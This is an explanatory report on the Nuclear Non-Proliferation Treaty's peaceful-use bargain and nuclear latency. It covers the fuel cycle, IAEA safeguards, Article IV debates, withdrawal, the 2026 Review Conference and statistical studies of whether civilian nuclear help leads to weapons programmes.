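# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's peaceful-use bargain and nuclear latency

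## How civilian nuclear technology overlaps with weapons, and what the treaty says

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty centres on the peaceful-use bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear industries to inspection. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the other parties promise to help them use it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. They kept their arsenals and agreed to negotiate on disarmament.

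Some of the civilian technology in this exchange can also make the explosive material for a bomb. A state can build the plants, train the engineers and accumulate the material while following every rule, and end up fairly close to having a weapon. Specialists call this nuclear latency. A similar issue has come up in artificial intelligence, where a system that only answers or designs on request may need only a small change to act by itself.

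### From the mine to used fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235. Uranium-235 matters most because slow neutrons split it readily, and each split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. This chain reaction heats a reactor and, when it runs much faster, powers a bomb.

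*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian delegate to the treaty negotiations, divides nuclear technology into five branches: mining, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing. These are also the stages uranium passes through in a civilian programme. A mill near the mine turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. A chemical plant converts the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the gas's share of uranium-235. Most enrichment plants today use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift outwards. One centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so operators connect many, each passing its product to the next. Most power reactors need uranium containing 3 to 5% uranium-235. A few designs, such as Canada's heavy-water reactors, run on natural uranium, which needs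 no enrichment.

The fuel factory turns the enriched gas into a solid oxide, presses it into pellets and seals the pellets in metal rods. Inside the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Every uranium-fuelled power reactor therefore makes plutonium. Plutonium makes up roughly 1% of ordinary used fuel, where it is mixed with the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms.

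The owner can store the used fuel as it is or send it for reprocessing, which chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste. The separated plutonium can be blended with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel and go back into a reactor.

### Where fuel-making and bomb-making meet

Diplomats call enrichment and reprocessing sensitive technology because they are the two steps at which a civilian plant can produce weapon material. Goodman (2026), who wrote *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* after a thirty-year career at the US State Department, explains that an enrichment plant can supply reactors or weapons, and that reprocessing yields plutonium that can be used in weapons.

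Uranium for reactor fuel and uranium for weapons differ in their degree of enrichment. Uranium below 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon builders usually aim for about 90%. Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time a plant has made reactor fuel at 4%. For example, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 of uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 175 atoms in total. Removing another 140 brings the mixture to 20%, and removing about 27 more brings it to 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, so the later steps take more work than this count suggests.

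Unlike uranium, plutonium does not need to be enriched for use in a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats nearly all plutonium as usable in an explosive, including plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The exception is plutonium containing at least 80% plutonium-238, which is rare. The radioactive material in used fuel protects the plutonium, but reprocessing separates the two.

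To plan its inspections, the agency needs to know how much nuclear material could be enough for a weapon and how fast a state could use it. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for the explosive.

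| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or other unirradiated compounds, including mixed-oxide fuel | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

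Besides the material, a usable weapon takes design and engineering work. The conversion times assume that the state has already finished and tested the weapon's other parts and has all the necessary factories ready.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that the significant quantity is a planning figure for inspectors and not, as many writers assume, the least material a bomb requires. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium plants about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so member states treat any revision as a political matter. Moore worries that a state might divert enough material for a weapon but less than the amount inspections aim to detect.

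Either figure is small compared with the amounts handled in a power programme. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. If that fuel is enriched to 4%, it contains 800 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. If the used fuel is 1% plutonium, it contains some 200 kg of plutonium, or twenty-five significant quantities. An enrichment plant big enough to feed a single reactor is therefore much bigger than a small weapons programme would need.

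### What the treaty says

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, seven of which are relevant here.

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them.
- Article II: the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or to seek help in making them.
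- Article III: the non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards, and all parties agree to supply them with nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards.
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to co-operate in it.
- Article V: the non-nuclear-weapon states are to share, at low cost, in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.
- Article VI: all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.
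- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Article IV sets out the civilian half of the bargain. Its first paragraph preserves every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. The right applies "without discrimination", as long as a party keeps its promises under Articles I and II. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must help develop civilian uses further, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. Goodman reads the first paragraph as recognising a right that sovereign states already had. The text does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued since the 1960s over whether the right includes them.

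The treaty also leaves room for some military uses of nuclear technology. Articles I and II ban only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may run a submarine on a reactor. The standard safeguards agreement lets the state take the fuel out of safeguards while the submarine is using it, once the state has made an arrangement with the IAEA and given assurances that none of the fuel will go into a weapon.

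### What inspectors check

The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its founding statute, which took effect in 1957, gave it the slightly conflicting jobs of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring that its own assistance served no military purpose. Article III of the treaty added the much larger task of checking whole countries.

The IAEA inspects under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must conclude. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, at home or under its control elsewhere, including material the state has failed to declare. Inspectors look for declared material that has gone missing, secret production at declared sites, and secret material or sites anywhere else in the country. In its glossary, the IAEA describes the result as credible assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance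 is impossible.

Most of the daily work resembles an audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends reports. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count and weigh items, take samples, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. They also visit new buildings to check them against the drawings the state supplied. The significant quantity and the conversion time together determine how often inspectors return, since the aim is to notice missing material before the state could have made it into a weapon part.

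Enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps closest to a weapon, are also the hardest to audit. At a reactor, an inspector can count fuel assemblies, each with its own identity. At an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the material is gas, liquid or powder in pipes and tanks, which the operator can only measure, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA calls the resulting gap in the records "material unaccounted for", and its glossary lists that gap among the places where a state might hide a diversion. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing has been diverted. Cameras, seals and more frequent checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

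Under early safeguards, inspectors spent nearly all their effort on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, had run a secret enrichment effort alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA already had the right to look for undeclared material, but it had few practical means of finding it.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear activity: uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit places outside their routine inspections, usually at a day's notice, under a power called complementary access. When a state has both the protocol and a comprehensive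 safeguards agreement in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country has stayed in peaceful use, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. Without the protocol, it can vouch only for the material the state has declared.

The IAEA's results for 2024, tabulated by Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, show the difference. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. For another 61 that had the protocol, it was still assessing whether they had undeclared activities and confirmed only that declared material remained in peaceful use. It made the same narrower finding for 31 states with only a comprehensive agreement. It made no finding for 15 states because they still used an old protocol for countries with very little nuclear material, which suspends most checks. The IAEA's board had already judged that arrangement a weakness in 2005, according to the agency's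 summary of 2024.

States may decline the Additional Protocol, but 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought it into force by 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA. Article III does not oblige the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has offered a list of civilian sites from which the agency may choose. They did so partly to answer the complaint that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

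Even the broader conclusion has a limit that matters for latency. When the IAEA analyses how a state might obtain weapon material, it deliberately does not judge whether the state intends to. An enrichment plant that operates as declared and keeps accurate records passes inspection, however much capability it gives its owner.

### Who belongs

The treaty is nearly universal, with 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially admit it. Their safeguards agreements apply only to specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, so much of their nuclear industry is not subject to inspection. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either. North Korea announced its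 withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons, but the count of 191 still includes it because the other parties have never settled its status.

Not every treaty member is under comprehensive IAEA inspection. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia as still lacking a comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024. None of the three has a significant nuclear industry. Iran does have one, and in November 2026 its members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

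## What each side promised, and how a state can leave

The promises in the NPT differ a good deal in strength. Non-nuclear-weapon states took on precise duties that inspectors can check. In return they received a few duties owed to them by other parties, a recognised right, and some hopes that the treaty does not guarantee.

| Promise | Who makes it, and to whom | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection (Articles II and III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states, to all parties | Firm duty, which the IAEA checks |
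| Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them (Article I) | Nuclear-weapon states, to all parties | Firm duty, with no inspectorate |
| To respect peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV, first paragraph) | All parties, to each other | Recognised right, which obliges nobody to supply anything |
| To facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information (Article IV, second paragraph) | All parties, to each other | Duty of effort, with no amount or date |
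| To help develop civilian uses further (same paragraph) | Parties "in a position to do so", especially to non-nuclear-weapon states | Duty of effort, with wide discretion |
| To negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties, to each other | Duty to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline for disarming |
| That the benefits of nuclear technology "should be available" to all (preamble) | Nobody in particular | Hope |

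Specialists disagree about which of these promises make up the bargain. Goodman includes the civilian ones. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) leaves them out, describing a "grand bargain" in which states forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for progress on disarmament.

### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

Governments offered each other civilian nuclear help well before they agreed on a ban. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such help to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953). He suggested that the nuclear powers give weapon-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them for uses such as agriculture and medicine, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs, and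 Eisenhower expected the knowledge to build them to reach other countries, possibly all of them.

Christopher Ford, who worked on treaty compliance at the US State Department under George W. Bush, traces this history in a chapter of *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010). He points out that Eisenhower asked suppliers to contribute only as far as "elementary prudence" allowed. In 1957, US intelligence estimated that up to ten countries could use civilian programmes to make at least a few simple weapons within a decade. That year, an American envoy told the UN that existing arsenals would deter anyone who diverted enough material for a few bombs. In Ford's account, US officials mainly feared a crippling attack, which a newcomer with a handful of weapons could not mount.

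Governments approved the creation of the IAEA in October 1956, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Countries that took the agency's help did not have to renounce nuclear weapons altogether, a requirement that came later with the NPT.

An eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva did most of the negotiating between 1965 and 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it and wrote the drafts. In 1965 the General Assembly set five principles for the treaty, one of which was "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker treats Article IV as an application of that principle.

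The first shared American and Soviet draft, of August 1967, recognised only the right to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in exchanging information. Rich countries as well as poor ones wanted more. That April, Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, had told parliament that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on unhindered civilian use of nuclear energy.

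Mexico proposed that parties able to help should have "the duty to contribute, according to their ability". Its delegate wanted a true legal obligation but admitted that the practical results would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada worried that "duty" might mean granting every request. Britain feared that some countries would expect to get for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The United States thought the wording was too sweeping. The January 1968 draft instead had parties "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker regards as weaker than a plain promise to contribute.

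Italy, which had little fuel of its own, asked for an inalienable right to obtain nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Its delegate argued that access to modern technology was of little use without a fuel supply that a country could always rely on. The final text mentions "equipment" and "materials", but only as things for the parties to exchange. Nigeria had more success with the phrase "undertake to facilitate", which required parties to help others exercise their right to take part in the exchange. Chile obtained the reference to the needs of developing areas.

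The committee turned down several stronger proposals. Spain wanted the exchange of information to cover "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". Romania wanted an "absolute right" to peaceful use. Nigeria suggested that the nuclear-weapon states let visiting scientists work with their own experts on nuclear explosives, to narrow the gap in knowledge. Goodman concludes that the negotiators left Article IV vague on purpose. The United States had told them that the exchange clause would not override its export controls or patents, or compel anyone to supply anything.

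### Whether civilian technology was the price

Many developing states think of civilian technology as payment for giving up the bomb. Their argument, which might be called the barter reading, runs roughly as follows:

1. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up a valuable military option, while five states kept theirs.
2. States do not give up such an option without getting something back.
3. What they got was civilian technology, together with a promise of disarmament.
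4. A supplier that withholds the technology is therefore failing to pay, and weakens the other side's reason to abstain.

The rival argument, the security reading, starts from what states gain when their neighbours have no bomb:

1. Every state is safer if its rivals do not acquire nuclear weapons.
2. The main return for one state's abstention is therefore the abstention of others, with inspections to give early warning of cheating.
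3. States already had a right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article IV records that they keep it while they honour their other promises.
4. A supplier may therefore refuse technology that would bring a state close to a weapon.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the second of these points in a 1979 report for the US government. Henry Sokolski and George Perkovich, two American non-proliferation specialists, took up the argument in a 2005 newspaper article, which Sokolski reprints. They wrote that the NPT "is a nuclear nonproliferation treaty, not a nuclear bartering tool". If it entitled a state to everything short of a finished bomb, they argued, it would give legal cover to what it was meant to stop. When a contract has several possible meanings, they would choose the one that best serves its main purpose.

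Ford reaches a similar view with a different argument. He argues that the parties committed themselves to sharing the benefits of nuclear energy but left the choice of technology to case-by-case judgement about the risk. He reads "fullest possible" as a limit that allows for considerations such as cost and proliferation risk. He concedes, however, that it is legally possible to read the treaty as granting firm rights, at least in the first paragraph of Article IV.

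The negotiating record gives the barter reading more support than these critics allow. The General Assembly had asked for a balance of obligations, and the civilian clauses grew with each draft because non-nuclear states pressed for them. In August 1967, Italy's foreign minister proposed that nuclear-weapon states transfer set amounts of fissionable material to the others to offset the treaty's burdens. The committee never seriously examined the idea. But when the United States presented the final wording in May 1968, its delegate described the exchange clause as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others able to contribute. The General Assembly went further in its resolution commending the treaty, stating that signatories "will be able to acquire source and special fissionable materials" for peaceful purposes.

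That last assurance, however, is in the resolution, not the treaty. Italy had asked for a treaty right to supplies and did not get one. If states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for technology, the parties never settled how much each would receive, and nothing in the treaty releases a state from its promise if it receives less than it expected.

Suppliers also did not reserve the technology for states that had renounced nuclear weapons. US Secretary of State William Rogers said in Senate hearings in 1969 that the treaty did not distinguish between nuclear co-operation with signatories and with non-signatories. In 1975, developing countries asked for preferential treatment for treaty members. The IAEA objected to this in its own technical assistance, which it gives to its member states whether or not they have joined the NPT. The United States then began favouring treaty members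 in part of its aid, but in 2005 it started negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement with India, which had stayed outside the treaty and tested nuclear weapons.

The security reading also has difficulties. It explains the first paragraph of Article IV well, but the second paragraph goes beyond recording an existing right and obliges parties to facilitate exchange and help with development. The reading also doesn't easily explain why so many governments spent two years asking for these clauses if mutual abstention was reward enough. And a state gets less security from its neighbours' promises if one of those neighbours is among the five states that kept the bomb.

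Sokolski and Perkovich's rule of interpretation does not settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about the treaty's main purpose. Sokolski and Perkovich think it was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of the states that negotiated Article IV saw the treaty as a package in which civilian nuclear development helped make the ban on weapons acceptable.

On balance, the record supports a weak version of the barter reading. Civilian help was part of the deal, and suppliers accepted a duty to try to provide it, but they refused to commit to supplying any particular reactor, fuel or plant. A developing country can fairly complain that a rich one is making no effort, but it has a much weaker case for demanding a specific technology. The exchange clause does not settle whether a state may build its own enrichment plant.

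### What suppliers have delivered

The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this increase is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership would explain, and that it outpaced the world economy by a similar margin. Much of the money goes to uses other than electricity. For example, the agency helps poorer countries set up radiation therapy for cancer, and it breeds and releases sterilised male insects to suppress pests such as the flies that spread sleeping sickness.

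The programme is still small. If divided equally, $156 million would come to less than $1 million for each of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states, while a large power reactor costs billions. Most nuclear co-operation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968 and 31 have it now. The treaty did not cause all of this growth, since many countries would have bought reactors anyway, but Goodman argues that it encouraged donors. Some have given the IAEA extra money for projects in member states, as a visible benefit of joining.

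Developing states have complained since the 1970s that suppliers hold back the most useful technology. In 1978 the United States passed a law that required its partners to renegotiate their nuclear agreements and restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Many developing countries protested at the UN that year against tighter controls on nuclear exports. At the 2005 Review Conference, the treaty members' five-yearly meeting, Cuba called export controls a violation of the NPT and said they should end. Iran claimed in 2009 that it was entitled to compensation for the effect of such rules on its programme.

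Goodman finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. He also notes that the safeguards condition in Article III is itself a form of export control. He looks at the growth of aid and nuclear power, which has been considerable, but this only partly addresses the complaints, which are mostly about specific items that suppliers refuse to sell, such as enrichment plants.

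### Leaving the treaty

A state leaving under Article X must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that led to its decision. The events must relate to the subject of the treaty, but the departing state judges for itself whether they are serious enough. Sokolski considers these requirements far too easy to meet.

The civilian half of the bargain makes the exit clause more important. A state can import equipment, train its engineers and build up nuclear material as a member, and then give notice of withdrawal. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so most inspections would end just as the state was released from its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The state would keep its plants and material unless a supplier had a separate right to them.

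North Korea is the only state that has tried to leave. It joined in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste, North Korea announced that it would withdraw. That June, after talks with the United States, it suspended the announcement one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it needed to wait only one more day, because the rest of the notice period had already passed in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

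Other governments disputed that calculation, and some questioned whether North Korea's reasons met the standard in Article X. The dispute over timing had little practical effect, since a new three-month notice would have expired in April 2003 anyway.

Because amending Article X is close to impossible, reformers have mostly tried to attach consequences to withdrawal. One proposal is to hold a state responsible, even after it leaves, for violations it committed as a member. This follows from ordinary treaty law, and the Security Council affirmed it in Resolution 1887 of 2009. The same resolution encouraged suppliers to write a right of return into their export contracts, so that they could reclaim equipment and material, along with any plutonium made with them, if the buyer left its safeguards agreement.

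Ford also asks whether a state that breaks the rules but stays in the treaty can regain its civilian rights simply by promising to comply, or must first give up what it acquired illegally, as courts sometimes require in civil cases. If it could keep everything, a state would have little to lose by cheating.

A right of return would be hard to enforce. A reactor that has been running for years is difficult to ship back, and a state that has just left the treaty is unlikely to let the supplier dismantle it. Its engineers would also keep what they had learned. The rule would have achieved little against North Korea, which had itself built the reactor that made its plutonium. The threat of losing imported fuel and spare parts might do more to restrain a state that needs them to generate its electricity.

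### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and, like the two before it, ended without an agreed document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

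In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The president of the conference, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw no possible compromise and never put the draft forward for adoption.

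The two governments blamed each other. The US delegate, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), said that Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons and were using the conference to distort the facts. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, gives more weight to American insistence on the sentence about Iran. No government formally blocked the document, because Viet never called for a decision.

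Removing that sentence might not have been enough. Chatham House considers Iran the primary cause but points to other disputes that could easily have emerged. Viet had already upset South Korea, Japan and several European states by dropping paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because of Russian objections. On the final day the United States proposed keeping at least the section on how to improve future reviews, but Russia and China opposed that too.

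The draft had also become much weaker on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states removed wording that would have committed them to beginning negotiations, or even to pursuing discussions urgently. The draft now called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February, so non-nuclear-weapon states had some reason to feel that they were keeping their promise while the nuclear-weapon states were not.

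Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded the parties that a failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, compares the treaty to the UN climate convention, whose summits often produce weak results but keep governments talking within a common framework. Viet, however, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The parties did agree to hold the next Review Conference in 2031.

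## Whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons programmes

The peaceful-use bargain assumes that suppliers can share civilian nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons. Since 2009, political scientists have tested this by comparing states that received nuclear help with those that did not. Their results depend heavily on what they count as help.

Energy for Growth Hub, an advocacy group, points out that more than 30 countries have commercial nuclear power plants and only nine have nuclear weapons, so power plants clearly don't routinely lead to weapons. But seven of those nine countries also have power plants, and the count can't show whether the plants helped them build weapons.

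The main argument that civilian nuclear help is dangerous is that training, reactors and fuel-making plants make a later weapons programme cheaper. A government might then start one in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing. A civilian programme also gives the government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. On the other hand, a state with reactors attracts more attention from foreign intelligence agencies and often depends on fuel that foreign suppliers can cut off.

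### Four ways of counting help

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) covers agreements between governments on peaceful nuclear co-operation. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) covers only sensitive assistance, meaning help that gives a state weapon material, the means to make it, or a bomb design. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) covers power reactors and cites 2014 work by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow on the IAEA's technical assistance.

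All of them used records of many countries year by year, and adjusted for other influences such as industrial capacity and military rivalries.

| Study | Help counted | Years | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme, and acquiring a bomb | Both more likely, especially for states facing security threats |
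| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | 1945–2000 | Acquiring a bomb | Risk about eight times as high |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on uranium, reactor fuel and reactors | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme in a given year | Probability rises from 0.14% to 0.75% as active projects rise from 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction | 1954–2000 | Starting a weapons programme | Odds 40% higher, which could easily be chance |

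Fuhrmann makes the broadest claim, arguing that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that even help most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes weapons more likely to spread. In the 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood that countries would seek weapons.

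Four scholars, including Kroenig, responded to the 2009 article in the journal that had published it. Fuhrmann took part in the exchange, which appeared as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own study differs greatly in which nuclear help it counts. It leaves out scientific exchanges, help with uranium mining, and the construction of research and power reactors, all of which Kroenig considers less relevant to a weapons programme.

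### Why agreements look dangerous and reactors do not

Fuhrmann and Miller appear to reach opposite conclusions mostly because they classify the same countries differently. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller lists Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria among them, and also counts these five among the seven states that sought weapons after 1954 without a nuclear energy programme. A researcher who counts agreements will therefore tend to treat the five as having received civilian help, while one who counts reactors will not.

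Researchers can measure civilian nuclear help by counting agreements or power reactors, and neither method is obviously wrong. Counting agreements covers the training and research that a state can get without building a power station, but it also includes promises that were never carried out. Counting power reactors fits the decision governments usually face, which is whether to sell one. However, it leaves out research reactors, including the Canadian-supplied one in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

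Miller's raw figures depend heavily on which reactors are counted. Countries with a power reactor in operation had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.25% for other countries. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, to 0.51% against 0.20%. These percentages come from about fifteen new weapons programmes, only four of which began in countries building or running a power reactor.

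Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller adjusted for this, most of the apparent effect of reactors disappeared. Miller ran nine versions of the analysis, and in seven of them countries with reactors were slightly less likely to seek weapons. None of the nine results was statistically significant, so chance could account for all of them. With so few cases, though, the method could easily miss a moderate effect, a limitation Miller acknowledges. In the version that found 40% higher odds of seeking weapons for countries with reactors, countries with a basic level of industrial capacity had seven times the odds of those without it.

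Brown and Kaplow's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the most sensitive technology matters. The IAEA has refused to help with enrichment or reprocessing since 1977. The projects Brown and Kaplow counted were about finding uranium, making fuel, and designing or running reactors, and made up under 6% of the agency's project spending in 2010. Yet states with more of these projects were more likely to have a weapons programme, even when Brown and Kaplow adjusted for the number of other IAEA projects and whether the state generated nuclear electricity. A former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

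The increase is large in relative terms, but the resulting probability is still only 0.75%. The increase would be greater for a state that already had other reasons to want a bomb. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the estimated probability of a weapons programme by 12 percentage points.

### States that want a bomb may ask for help

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is selection. Suppliers do not choose recipients of nuclear help at random, so the states that receive it may already have differed from the others.

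Civilian nuclear agreements can appear to raise the risk of a weapons programme even when they have no effect, if states that already want a bomb are more likely to sign them. Suppose 10 of 100 states want a bomb, and half of those 10 will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. Eight of the 10 sign civilian agreements because they want the training, and 27 of the other 90 also sign. Four of the 35 states with agreements then start a weapons programme, or 11%, compared with one of the 65 without, or under 2%. The rate is about seven times higher among states with agreements.

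Suppliers also choose which states to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that governments give civilian nuclear help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies and the enemies of their enemies, and found little evidence that concern about proliferation guides them. Kroenig likewise reports that states are more likely to provide sensitive assistance when they share an enemy with the recipient. But a state with dangerous enemies already has a reason to want nuclear weapons, so suppliers' choices would also make help look more harmful than it is.

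Selection can also have the opposite effect, making reactors look safer than they are, if suppliers refuse them to the countries they trust least. Miller finds little sign of this. The United States and others tried to stop Libya and Iran from getting power reactors, but they succeeded only with Libya, and both countries had already started weapons programmes.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Kroenig matched cases of sensitive assistance with cases where a state similar in wealth, industry, alliances, rivalries and other characteristics had received none. The estimated effect grew, with assistance making the risk of acquiring a bomb more than thirteen times as high. But none of these characteristics directly measures how badly a government wanted the bomb. Kroenig's comparison among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes is a more useful check, because all of them presumably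 wanted the bomb to some degree. In that comparison, sensitive assistance made the risk of acquiring one a little over four times as high. Even among these countries, though, the more determined governments may have searched harder for a supplier.

Brown and Kaplow tested whether nuclear help comes before weapons programmes, as it should if it encourages them. They found that states with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, although the result fell just short of conventional statistical significance. They found no such lag for states continuing an existing programme, and concluded that those states may have been seeking out useful projects. Three years may not be long enough to settle the question, since a government can want a bomb well before the recorded start of its programme.

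In Miller's records, states often began seeking nuclear weapons before they started building power reactors. Seventeen states sought weapons between 1954 and 2009, and ten of them had a nuclear energy programme while doing so. Only five of the ten (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started building a power reactor before their weapons programme began. Iran had suspended work on its reactor by then. Only Argentina had one running, and scholars still disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

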